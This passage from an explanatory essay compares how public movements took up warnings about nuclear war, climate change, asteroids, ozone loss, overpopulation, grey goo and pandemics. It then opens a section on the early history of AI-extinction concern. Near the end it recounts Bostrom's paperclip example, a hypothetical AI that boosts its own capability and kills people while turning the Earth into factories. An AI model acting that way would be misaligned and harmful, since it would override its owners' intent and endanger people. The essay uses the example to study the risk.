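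Boyer allows that some of the complacency may have been reasonable. The danger depends on the chance of a war as well as the number of bombs, and that chance probably fell after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The movement also declined at different times in different countries. About half a million people in 20 countries joined the Easter marches in 1964, after the American movement had shrunk.

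### A demand that fit on a ballot

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, entered the field as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a complete test ban had stalled because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three, and she wondered why nobody had settled on five.

By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. Forsberg persuaded them to ask both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying them. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she and another activist then planned to win over the peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. The campaign turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put its headquarters in St. Louis, in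 the middle of the country.

The freeze was simple enough to overcome the complaint that nuclear strategy was too complicated for ordinary citizens. People could agree that both sides should stop building more missiles without knowing a missile's range. The proposal could also go on a ballot.

| Date | Who voted | Result for the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | Won in 59 of 62 |
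| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Won in 159 of 180 |
| Autumn 1982 | 10 states | Won in 9 |
| Autumn 1982 | Washington, DC, and 37 cities and counties | Won in all but 3 |
| May 1983 | US House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| October 1983 | US Senate | Rejected, 58 to 40 |

On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York, in the largest political demonstration in the United States up to that time. That autumn's votes on a nuclear freeze covered about a third of the American electorate. More than 2.3 million people signed the freeze campaign's petitions. Five polls in 1983 found on average 72 percent for the freeze and 20 percent against.

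The best evidence that broad movements took up the cause is the range of organisations that endorsed it. They included the National Council of Churches, the Roman Catholic Church, the Synagogue Council of America, and the nurses' and school administrators' associations. They also included 25 national unions and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, although organised labour had been rather hawkish for most of the Cold War. Members had joined these organisations for other reasons, such as to worship or to bargain over wages. Like the abolitionists, the campaigners could use existing networks instead of building their own.

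Endorsing a freeze required little commitment, however. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 of the 50 states with 59 percent of the vote. If 72 percent of voters still supported the freeze, as in the 1983 polls, then at least 31 percent must have supported it and voted for Reagan anyway, since 72 and 59 add up to 131. For these people, the freeze was not a high enough priority to decide their vote.

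### Did talk of winnable war start it?

Campaigners could cite the plans and statements of Reagan's own officials, who were planning a vast increase in nuclear weapons. Some spoke of fighting and winning a nuclear war. In an interview published in January 1982, T. K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, said everyone would survive an attack if there were enough shovels for people to dig holes and cover them with doors and three feet of earth.

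But the freeze won its first ballots, in Massachusetts, on the same day Reagan was elected. Forsberg had proposed it in a speech in December 1979, the month NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Peace Magazine adds two earlier causes. The end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups to return to the subject of nuclear war, and radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants had revived old fears. The Three Mile Island accident, for instance, happened nine months before Forsberg's speech.

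Arms policy and the worsening Cold War therefore seem to have restarted the movement, and Reagan's team probably made it much larger. By mid-1982 the campaign was established in three quarters of US congressional districts. Europe followed a similar course, and the biggest protests there opposed missiles that were about to be deployed in the protesters' own countries.

Americans' beliefs about nuclear war itself had changed surprisingly little in surveys since the 1940s. They already believed such a war would be terrible, but in the early 1980s they also had a reason to think it might be close and a proposal to support.

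The freeze is harder than the test ban to explain with theories that expect people to act only on present harm, because nobody was falling ill from the new missiles. Organisers did appeal to a present grievance by giving the New York rally the theme "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", at a time of high unemployment and cuts to social programmes. But it seems unlikely that a million people came mainly about the budget. A danger with no current victims seems able to attract a mass movement if enough people expect to become victims soon.

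### The extinction argument arrived late

In December 1983, the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study of what they called nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, above the clouds that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight, leaving the ground dark and cold. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war cooled continental interiors to between −15 and −25 °C, and the cold lasted for months. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might have a comparable effect. In a companion paper, a group of biologists said they could not rule out human extinction.

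A scientific case for extinction and vivid images did not keep the movement growing. The scientific case had a mechanism, numbers and a famous spokesman, just what an existential-risk campaigner might have wanted. But it came more than a year after the New York rally and the state ballots, and the Senate had already rejected the freeze. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, reached about 100 million Americans in November 1983. According to Wittner, media coverage of the campaign fell off rapidly after that year.

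Extinction was already part of the campaign before then. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, a bestseller in 1982, argued that a nuclear war might end the species and that this possibility alone was reason enough to act. But the freeze campaigners would probably have made the same demand if they had expected a war to kill only half of humanity. Bostrom suspected much the same of Cold War peace activists.

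The scientific forecasts also became less apocalyptic. By 1986, two other climate scientists using a more detailed model had found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. They thought extinction was extremely unlikely. Later studies have revived part of the concern. One from 2022 estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Nearly 3 billion would still be alive, so this would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

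### Did the marches change anything?

The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises Wittner's view that public opinion, driven by the antinuclear movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. He relies partly on a correlation, since governments pursued arms control more vigorously when the movement was strongest.

Wittner's best case is Reagan. In April 1982, shortly after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House saw the freeze campaign as a possible threat to Reagan's re-election, and that McFarlane had run a group of officials from across the government to oppose it. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found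 no evidence that the Soviets directed it. In autumn 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

Some historians, including Paul Lettow, reply that Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons and would have sought deep cuts anyway. Reagan's remark to his secretary of state supports both views. He was plainly thinking about public pressure, but few politicians under pressure would have thought of abolishing all nuclear weapons, an idea that horrified his advisers.

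The correlation between mass protest and arms control is weaker than it looks. A frightening crisis can send people into the streets and leaders to the negotiating table at the same time, even if neither group pays attention to the other. The Cuban missile crisis scared Kennedy and Khrushchev as well as the students. Two major agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first US–Soviet arms limits of 1972, also came during years that Boyer describes as apathetic, when the mass movement was quiet but Pugwash and professional arms controllers were busy.

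The protesters also lost some of their main fights. Reagan never negotiated a freeze. The new American missiles began arriving in Europe in November 1983, a month after some of the largest demonstrations the continent had seen. A treaty did remove them four years later, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He often met Western activists and publicly credited their ideas, although he had reasons to flatter them, and a struggling economy gave him other motives for cutting weapons. He later said that models of nuclear winter had also been a great stimulus to him. If so, the handful of scientists behind those models may have had their largest effect through him.

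On balance, the evidence that the movement changed what Reagan said is good, because the timing is close and his own officials described the pressure. It probably also made him more eager to negotiate. It is much harder to show that the movement was necessary for the large arms reductions, since they depended so heavily on Gorbachev.

The movement may also have had a less visible effect, helping to keep most countries from building the bomb. Kennedy feared there might be 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s. Beard and Bronson count only ten countries that have ever built nuclear weapons, although as many as 56 may have been capable of trying. One of the ten, South Africa, gave its weapons up. Wittner credits public revulsion for this restraint, but American promises to defend allies and the cost of a weapons programme must also have mattered.

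### What was left afterwards

The freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987, and their successor, Peace Action, still exists, as do CND, Pugwash and the *Bulletin*. In 1991 the *Bulletin* set its clock back to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. The public has paid less attention to nuclear issues since the Cold War, according to CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?*

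People had better reason to relax in 1992 than in 1964. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has 12,187 today, a fall of about 83 percent, by an estimate quoted in nuclear-news' *26 September International Day for the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The remaining weapons could still destroy every large city in the countries that own them, and the public had largely stopped watching by the time the reductions slowed.

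The main success since then came without a mass movement. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of disarmament groups, worked with diplomats from small countries on a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. Delegates adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. At the treaty's first review conference in New York, its members adopted a declaration on 4 December 2026 attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund for this (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

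Meanwhile the danger has probably been growing again. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026), though the setting now also accounts for climate change and new technologies. The Bulletin's nuclear experts pointed to the war in Ukraine, fighting between India and Pakistan, and attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired the next month. Wittner puts the world's spending on nuclear weapons in 2025 at $119 billion, 19 percent more than the year before.

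In a November 2025 YouGov poll, 46 percent of Americans thought their country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and about two thirds worried about experiencing one. In a February 2026 poll reported by Issues & Insights (2026), 62 percent were concerned about nuclear conflict with Russia or China, but only 27 percent were very concerned. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 91 percent of voters wanted a new agreement that would keep or lower the expiring treaty's limits. That is well above the 72 percent who once supported the freeze, though the questions differ and the freeze was a more ambitious proposal.

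No anti-nuclear rally like that of 1982 has followed. The huge protests against President Trump in 2025 focused mainly on domestic issues, and The Nation (2025) complained that speakers gave nuclear weapons too little attention. Several peace groups are trying to revive the freeze campaign and link it to those protests, as their predecessors had linked theirs to churches and unions. *Mushroom cloud rises over Liverpool as protesters call on Burnham* (McCarrick, 2026) describes CND members in protective suits lying down under a 20-foot inflatable mushroom cloud in September 2026. In *How Fear of Nuclear Armageddon Leads Me to Protest* (nuclear-news, 2026), Scott Fina, who has protested against nuclear weapons for nearly two decades, describes a "tiny protest gathering" at Vandenberg, a missile base in California.

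## What happened with climate change, asteroids and other global threats?

Ten years after scientists first warned about the atomic bomb, a third of Japan's population had signed a petition against it. Climate change took at least twice as long to draw a large crowd. Asteroids have never drawn one, though governments now search for them. Overpopulation alarmed millions of people almost at once, but famine on the predicted scale never happened.

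### Thirty-one years from the Senate to the streets

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. He expected this to take thousands of years and thought colder countries might benefit. In 1965 a panel of scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson about the gas, and in 1979 another panel, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that a doubling would cause 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming. Both panels were small groups of scientists from universities and government laboratories who advised the White House, much like the experts in Haas's theory.

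Many Americans first heard of climate change on 23 June 1988, when James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee he was 99 percent certain that the recent warming was not natural variation. It was about 37 °C in Washington that day, and drought was ruining crops in the Midwest. Before the end of the year, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the science, and in 1992 they signed a UN climate treaty. As with the 2022 Act on catastrophic risk, officials made a loose commitment before any mass movement asked for one.

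Environmental groups attended the yearly UN climate summits from 1995, but *New kids on the block* (de Moor, De Vydt and colleagues, 2020) treats the 2009 Copenhagen summit as the turning point for international protest. Up to 100,000 people demonstrated there, 21 years after Hansen's testimony. Campaigners had presented the summit as a now-or-never chance, so when governments failed to agree on a strong treaty, many supporters lost heart and left. Smaller groups continued with protest camps and campaigns to make institutions sell their shares in oil companies.

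On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, who was 15, sat down alone outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. Others soon joined her, as in Granovetter's crowd. Fridays for Future, the campaign that grew out of her strike, brought out an estimated one million people on 15 March 2019 and six million in the last third of September, according to de Moor and colleagues. *7.6 million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (350.org Team, 2019) gave a higher count for the September week, though 350.org was campaigning for the strikes. Even 7.6 million is about one in a thousand people then alive, but in Germany more than a million people marched on a single day, or roughly one in 80 of the population.

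The basic science had been public for decades before this happened in 2018. To explain the timing, Saunders, Doherty and Hayes (2020), in *A New Climate Movement?*, point to an IPCC report that October on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. The report probably helped the protests spread, but Thunberg had started hers seven weeks before it came out, after a summer of drought and forest fires in Sweden.

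### How much of it was about extinction?

Extinction Rebellion, a British group that uses mass, peaceful lawbreaking to pressure governments, declared its rebellion in London on 31 October 2018. Many members joined after hearing a touring talk called "Heading for Extinction (and what to do about it)". Thierry (2023), in *Heading for Extinction*, compared four versions of the talk and interviewed their writers, whom Thierry knew from taking part in the group.

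Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, wrote the first version of its talk for very few people. He thought that if you told an audience humanity was going to die out, 99 percent might be driven away, but 1 percent might be ready to do something dramatic. He wanted 1,000 people willing to go to prison and thought 300 meetings would find them, or three to four per meeting. In April 2019, protesters blocked parts of central London for about ten days, and Saunders and colleagues report that police arrested 1,076 people. That is close to Hallam's number, though a night in a police cell is a much smaller sacrifice than a prison sentence.

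Hallam also showed a graph of Arctic sea ice and told audiences to expect it to reach zero by 2022. At its lowest point that year, the ice still covered about 4.7 million square kilometres, more than the area of the European Union.

Later editors made the talk less frightening. They acknowledged uncertainty and named their sources in the second version, and kept close to the IPCC in the third so that nobody could accuse the group of scaremongering. By 2020 the fifth version had only a few slides on the science. Its editors blamed governments and companies, talked about justice, and played down arrest. One of them told Thierry, "we're reaching out to less and less radical people as we grow".

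This is unusually direct evidence of how an extinction message can change when a group wants more members. Hallam used the message to find the committed few, and his successors thought it would put off everyone else. They also had other reasons to change the talk. The pandemic had moved meetings online, where a long lecture worked badly, and volunteer speakers complained that the science was too heavy. Thierry studied what the editors intended, not how many people each version recruited, so we don't know whether the gentler talk worked better.

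Saunders and colleagues surveyed people at the group's two big London protests in 2019. The average participant was 41, and 85 percent had a degree. Frustration, worry and anger about climate change were more common than fear, and few people felt hopeless. Nearly 96 percent said they were acting from civic duty or moral responsibility, and far more mentioned solidarity than self-interest. McCarthy and Zald would have called many of them conscience constituents.

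Fridays for Future put more weight on fairness between generations. Its members told politicians to listen to the science and keep to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. De Moor and colleagues thought this demand was easy to accept but vague, and that the movement might need something more definite to last. They contrasted it with an earlier Friends of the Earth campaign, which asked for a specific law and got the UK Climate Change Act in 2008.

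The word "extinction" also fits climate change less well than the banners suggested. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) finds the word everywhere in climate activism but rarely in philosophers' writing on climate justice. Toby Ord found it hard to see how even 13 °C of warming could kill everyone directly, because people could still grow food in some regions. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century at about 1 in 1,000. McLaughlin replies that scientists have done little research on such high temperatures and that warming could do its worst damage indirectly, for example by making wars and epidemics more likely. But McLaughlin does not claim that extinction is likely.

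Most of the evidence suggests that climate change is a global catastrophic risk, as defined here, rather than an existential one. The largest movement to use the language of extinction was therefore campaigning about a danger that several leading writers on the subject thought unlikely to cause extinction. Its members still had good reasons to march, because floods and failed harvests are worth preventing even if humanity would survive them.

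### What did the protests change?

The best-documented effects of climate activism are on public opinion and media coverage. *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a review of 50 studies, finds strong evidence that activism shifts both towards climate action, although the results vary with place and tactics. In one German study described by the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, concern about climate change rose by about 1.2 percentage points after protests. The review also finds moderate evidence that activism affects voting and how much politicians talk about the climate. Evidence that protest directly changes policy is scarcer.

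Politicians also noticed the climate protests. A 2023 study by Schürmann found that German legislators whose districts had more Fridays for Future protests posted more about the climate on Facebook and engaged more with climate policy in parliamentary debates. The Climate Emergency Fund, which summarises the study in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), funds protest groups and so has an interest in showing that protest works.

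Kenward and Brick (2024) studied the London blockade of April 2019 in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, using surveys of 832 people before the protest, 540 of them during it and 442 afterwards. Environmental concern rose, and people became more divided about activism but not about the environment. In a separate experiment with 1,441 people, a BBC report and a video by Extinction Rebellion each increased support for activism, while an article from the *Daily Mail*, a right-wing newspaper, reduced it.

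Extinction Rebellion collected these data and Kenward was a member, but he and Brick published most of their analysis plan before they looked at the results. A bigger problem is that the surveys can't separate the protesters' effect from that of other events that month. In the middle of the blockade, for example, the BBC broadcast a prime-time documentary on climate change by David Attenborough, the country's best-known naturalist. Kenward and Brick also found no sign of major growth in collective action or of better policy.

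The climate protests may have made Britain's net-zero law easier to pass, but they did not put it on the agenda. The government had asked its advisers about a net-zero date two weeks before Extinction Rebellion announced itself. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, and in June Britain committed itself by law to net-zero emissions by 2050, 25 years later than the group wanted.

Extinction Rebellion's strategy relied on research suggesting that a peaceful movement can transform a country once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. In Britain that would be about 2.3 million people, but the group brought out tens of thousands, less than 0.2 percent of the population. The research was also mostly about overthrowing dictators, which people can do in a few weeks, whereas replacing every gas boiler in Britain would take decades.

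German ministers announced a climate package on 20 September 2019, the day more than a million people marched in Germany. The package included a carbon price starting at €10 a tonne, though the government's own environment agency estimated the damage from a tonne at €180. The Green party, whose votes the government needed in the upper house, then pushed the starting price to €25. The timing suggests that protest mattered, but most of the marchers had wanted far more than the package offered.

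### One party's cause

Climate change became a left-wing issue in America over time. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to say that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans. In a Pew survey in early 2020, after the school strikes, 78 percent of Democrats wanted climate change to be a top priority for the government, compared with 21 percent of Republicans.

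The division grew as the cost of acting became clear. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required America to cut its emissions, and fossil fuel companies and their allies paid for a campaign to make the science look doubtful. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, also became the best-known climate campaigner, which made it easier for Republicans to see climate change as a Democratic cause. The activists of 2018 still faced this problem. Hallam wanted to appeal to the right as well as the left, but Saunders and colleagues found almost no Conservative supporters among the protesters in London.

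In 2022 Democrats in Congress passed the largest climate law in American history, worth about $370 billion by early estimates, with no Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans cut much of it, and no Democrat voted for the cuts. Support from only one party is a weak basis for lasting commitment, because a movement can gain a great deal at one election and lose it at the next.

The marches have also shrunk. Weinz's *Die Klimabewegung ist nicht tot* compares the million-plus Germans who demonstrated in September 2019 with 75,000 at a strike in September 2024, a fall of more than 92 percent. Some former protesters had taken up other work for the same cause. One of those Weinz interviewed, Kathrin Henneberger, had become a Green member of parliament.

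The summer of 2026 should have helped the movement. Fridays for Future's call for a national strike on 13 November, *Klimastreik 13.11.2026* (2026), attributed 16,000 deaths in Germany that summer to the climate crisis, nearly as many as die on German roads in six years. It opened with these deaths rather than a distant catastrophe. Tens of thousands of people turned out at about 70 places, some holding illuminated letters that spelled "pay your climate debt", according to Deutschlandfunk's *Aufruf zum "Klimastreik* (2026). In Hamburg, 3,000 people took part, and Böhm (2026), in *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen*, reports that turnout there and in Bremen was lower than in the past. An Austrian strike four weeks earlier, also after record heat, drew about 10,000 people in Vienna by the organisers' count, according to News.at's *Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026).

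This counts against the theory that people will act once a danger has recent victims. But heat may be a poor test of that theory, because most of its victims are old and die separately, often with another cause on the death certificate, so nobody saw 16,000 people die in one place. Germans may also have worried more than before but no longer expected marching to help. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes climate activists as dealing with failure and asks whether more of them will turn to sabotage or violence, though it notes that the radical wing is much smaller than headlines suggest.

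### How astronomers managed without a movement

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In a layer of clay from the time of the extinction, they had found unusually high levels of iridium, a metal rare on the Earth's surface but common in asteroids. Their proposal led scientists to treat impacts as a serious subject, but politicians still tended to find it funny.

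In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed within 700,000 kilometres of the Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon. Astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. A society of aerospace engineers urged the government to study the danger, and in 1990 Congress told NASA to do so. The astronomer David Morrison, who led the work on detection, often said that fewer people were looking for dangerous asteroids than worked in a single McDonald's. In 1992 his group proposed six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Ten years of searching would have cost around $150 million, or 60 cents for each American.

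Congress did not pay for the six telescopes. In July 1994, pieces of a broken comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. That same month, a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find the large objects near the Earth. In 1998 NASA agreed to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. Astronomers reached the target a couple of years late and have now found more than 95 percent. None of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

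The impact on Jupiter gave people a picture of the disaster, which Wiener thought such risks lacked, without killing anyone. It led to an asteroid survey but not a movement. In a 2018 Pew poll, 62 percent of Americans said watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, far more than said the same of sending astronauts to Mars. Yet hardly anyone has ever marched about asteroids. A few astronomers and a few interested members of Congress were enough, because the remedy was cheap and nobody stood to lose by it. NASA already existed and favored telescope work. Congress could also see what it was getting, because the work produced a figure that rose every year.

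NASA missed its next target. In 2005 Congress told the agency to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. An object that size could destroy a large city, though not civilisation. Astronomers think there are about 25,000 of them, and had found a little under half by 2025. Congress did not provide enough money to meet the deadline, and voters did not complain when it passed. NASA's spending on the search roughly doubled, to about $40 million a year, after an unforeseen object some 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass.

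In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, the first successful test of deflection. Astronomers also handled a false alarm well in early 2025. For a few days they gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 about a 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Most people carried on as usual while astronomers published the figure, kept observing, and within weeks all but ruled out an impact.

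### Spray cans and sunburn

The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The danger of skin cancer was easy to understand, and people could use fewer CFCs by buying roll-on deodorant instead of spray. Many Americans stopped buying sprays well before the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

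In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first paper, and later tightened it from halving CFCs to phasing them out. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

Shoppers helped at the start, but no mass movement campaigned for the treaty on CFCs. As with asteroids, the experts had an easier job than climate scientists, because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and people could keep their refrigerators. The largest producer, DuPont, had resisted regulation for years before it decided that it could sell substitutes. Wiener's suspicion that such policies are favours to special interests may be partly right here, though it does not explain why DuPont needed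 so much persuading.

### The population bomb that did not go off

A broad movement can also take up a warning that turns out to be wrong. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*, which began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. David Brower, then at the Sierra Club, had encouraged him to write the book. It sold about two million copies, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on a popular late-night television show. Zero Population Growth, a group he helped to found, soon had more than 30,000 members. By the first Earth Day in 1970, population was one of the environmental movement's main concerns.

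World population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion. There were terrible famines in the 1970s, for example in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but nothing on the scale Ehrlich had predicted, and deaths from famine fell over the following decades. His warning probably did not prevent the disaster, because plant breeders had been developing high-yield wheat since the 1940s, Indian farmers were bringing in a record harvest in the year the book appeared, and birth rates in many countries were already falling.

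Judged only by the steps of uptake, the alarm about overpopulation was among the most successful warnings of the twentieth century, but its effects on policy were awful. India sterilised more than six million men in one year in the mid-1970s, many of them under threat of losing pay, housing or other benefits. In China, projections by a missile scientist, Song Jian, helped persuade leaders to adopt the one-child policy in 1980. Ehrlich was not responsible for either programme, and both governments had their own reasons, but the forecast of overpopulation made harsh measures easier to defend.

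### Grey goo and engineered germs

Public concern about grey goo lasted a much shorter time. The engineer Eric Drexler described the danger in 1986 in *Engines of Creation*, a book about building machines atom by atom. Few people outside a small circle of enthusiasts discussed the danger until April 2000, when Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, suggested in a magazine article that humanity should give up some research altogether. A bestselling thriller about a swarm of tiny machines followed in 2002. In 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried, and a Canadian campaign group called for a moratorium.

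Specialists then examined the idea of self-copying machines. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that they saw no prospect of such machines in the foreseeable future, and pointed instead to the possible toxicity of very small particles. Drexler agreed the same year that factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild. The subject largely disappeared from the news. In surveys from that time, most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so the public never had to change its mind. The checking was quick and took little effort, which is roughly what a society with many alarmed groups should hope for. It showed that the danger was remote but did not rule it out.

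Warnings about engineered germs are older and harder to dismiss. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules, which most scientists followed. Local people had a say in only a few places. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor worried that something dangerous might escape from Harvard's laboratories, and in 1976 the city council halted the riskiest work for several months.

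In 2011 two teams altered a deadly bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Other scientists protested, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind. The dispute involved a few hundred experts and very few members of the public.

The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years. Whatever the source of the virus, about two thirds of Americans in a 2023 YouGov poll thought it had probably or definitely come from a laboratory in China. Such an escape would resemble the earlier example of a germ that escapes and makes 200 people ill, but with tens of thousands of times as many victims. If that example were a good guide, COVID-19 should have led to a large movement for laboratory safety.

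Large numbers of people demonstrated during the pandemic, but mostly against lockdowns, masks and vaccine requirements. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion on preparing for future pandemics, and Congress provided only a small part of it. In May 2025 health ministries agreed on a pandemic treaty without the United States. President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous virus experiments that same month, and neither decision followed a mass campaign.

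The pandemic may have produced so little public demand for prevention, despite the harm it did, for several reasons. The suspected laboratory was in another country, and whether it was to blame became a partisan question before anyone had good evidence. Prevention also reminded people of restrictions they had hated. The people on internet forums who had warned about the virus in January 2020 kept working to prevent the next pandemic, but most people wanted to stop thinking about it, perhaps because the catastrophe had exhausted even those who might have joined a movement.

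### Seven threats compared

The table gives the number of years from the first organised or widely noticed expert warning to the first large protests, petitions or endorsements by existing mass organisations. These lags depend on the starting point chosen. Counting from Arrhenius instead of Hansen would make the climate lag more than a century, and counting from Thomas Malthus's 1798 warning would lengthen the population lag.

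| Threat | Who raised it | Years to mass uptake | Concrete harm people could point to | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Scientists building the bomb, 1945 | About 10 | Fallout on a fishing boat and in milk | Test ban, arms treaties; the weapons remain |
| Climate change | Climate scientists; Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 21 to Copenhagen, 31 to the school strikes | Heat, fires and floods | Treaties and national laws; emissions still too high for the agreed targets |
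| Asteroids | Physicists and astronomers, 1980 | None so far | A comet hitting Jupiter; broken windows in Chelyabinsk | Over 95% of the largest found, under half of the 140-metre class |
| Ozone loss | Two chemists, 1974 | 1 to 3 for a consumer boycott; no mass protest | Skin cancer | Global phase-out of CFCs |
| Overpopulation | A biologist and conservationists, 1968 | About 2 | Pictures of hunger abroad, crowding at home | Family planning, but also forced sterilisation |
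| Grey goo | An engineer, 1986 | None | None | Expert review; research continued |
| Engineered pandemics | Biologists, 1974 | None | COVID-19, if it came from a laboratory | Safety rules, funding pauses, a partial treaty |

Broad movements took up three of the seven threats, namely nuclear war, climate change and overpopulation. We can't infer from this how often they respond to such warnings, because the seven aren't a random sample from a complete list. Even if they were, three out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 82 percent.

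The column showing who raised each threat has the same problem. It lists a few experts every time, but historians looking for who raised an alarm usually stop once they find a few named people. A warning that began and stayed inside a ministry would probably not have made the list.

The cases also differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Ozone loss threatened people with skin cancer and did not divide the American parties for long, and the chemicals that caused it had a cheap substitute and came from a few companies. Climate change lacked most of these advantages when Hansen testified. Any one of them might explain why the ozone treaty took 13 years and worked, and two cases are too few to tell which. The threats also affected each other. Negotiators used the ozone treaty as a model for the climate, and people who doubted climate scientists in the 1990s often brought up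 Ehrlich.

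## How did concern about AI extinction travel from mailing lists to national politics?

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the fear that machines might cause a catastrophe by themselves to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good later discussed machines that could outthink people. The first people to found an organisation to prevent such a disaster met on email lists around the end of the twentieth century, when most of them were looking forward to superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything.

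### A list for people who were hard to shock

One list belonged to the Extropians, transhumanists who named themselves after the opposite of entropy, the natural tendency towards decay. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom's Oxford institute, the list's members included Bostrom, Drexler, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who had quit school as a teenager to teach himself. Other members later helped to start cryptocurrencies.

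In 2000 Yudkowsky and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute. It was named for the moment when machine intelligence would begin to change human life beyond recognition, which Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about as soon as possible. Within a few years he had decided that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless its makers gave it the right goals, and that nobody knew how to do this.

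Yudkowsky also started an email list called SL4, short for Shock Level 4. The name came from his scale of how strange a future people could hear about without alarm, which ran from 0 for existing technology to 4 for the Singularity. The list was for people at level 4, so it was a good way to find the few who would take his worry seriously. But he thought it was hard to introduce anyone to an idea more than one level above their own, and by his scale this worry was several levels above most voters.

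Bostrom wrote for academics. His best-known example is a powerful AI whose owners tell it to improve the output of a paperclip factory. It makes itself more capable so it can make more paperclips, and eventually converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It kills people because they are in the way and its goal includes nothing about sparing them, not because it is hostile to them.

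### Who paid for the worrying

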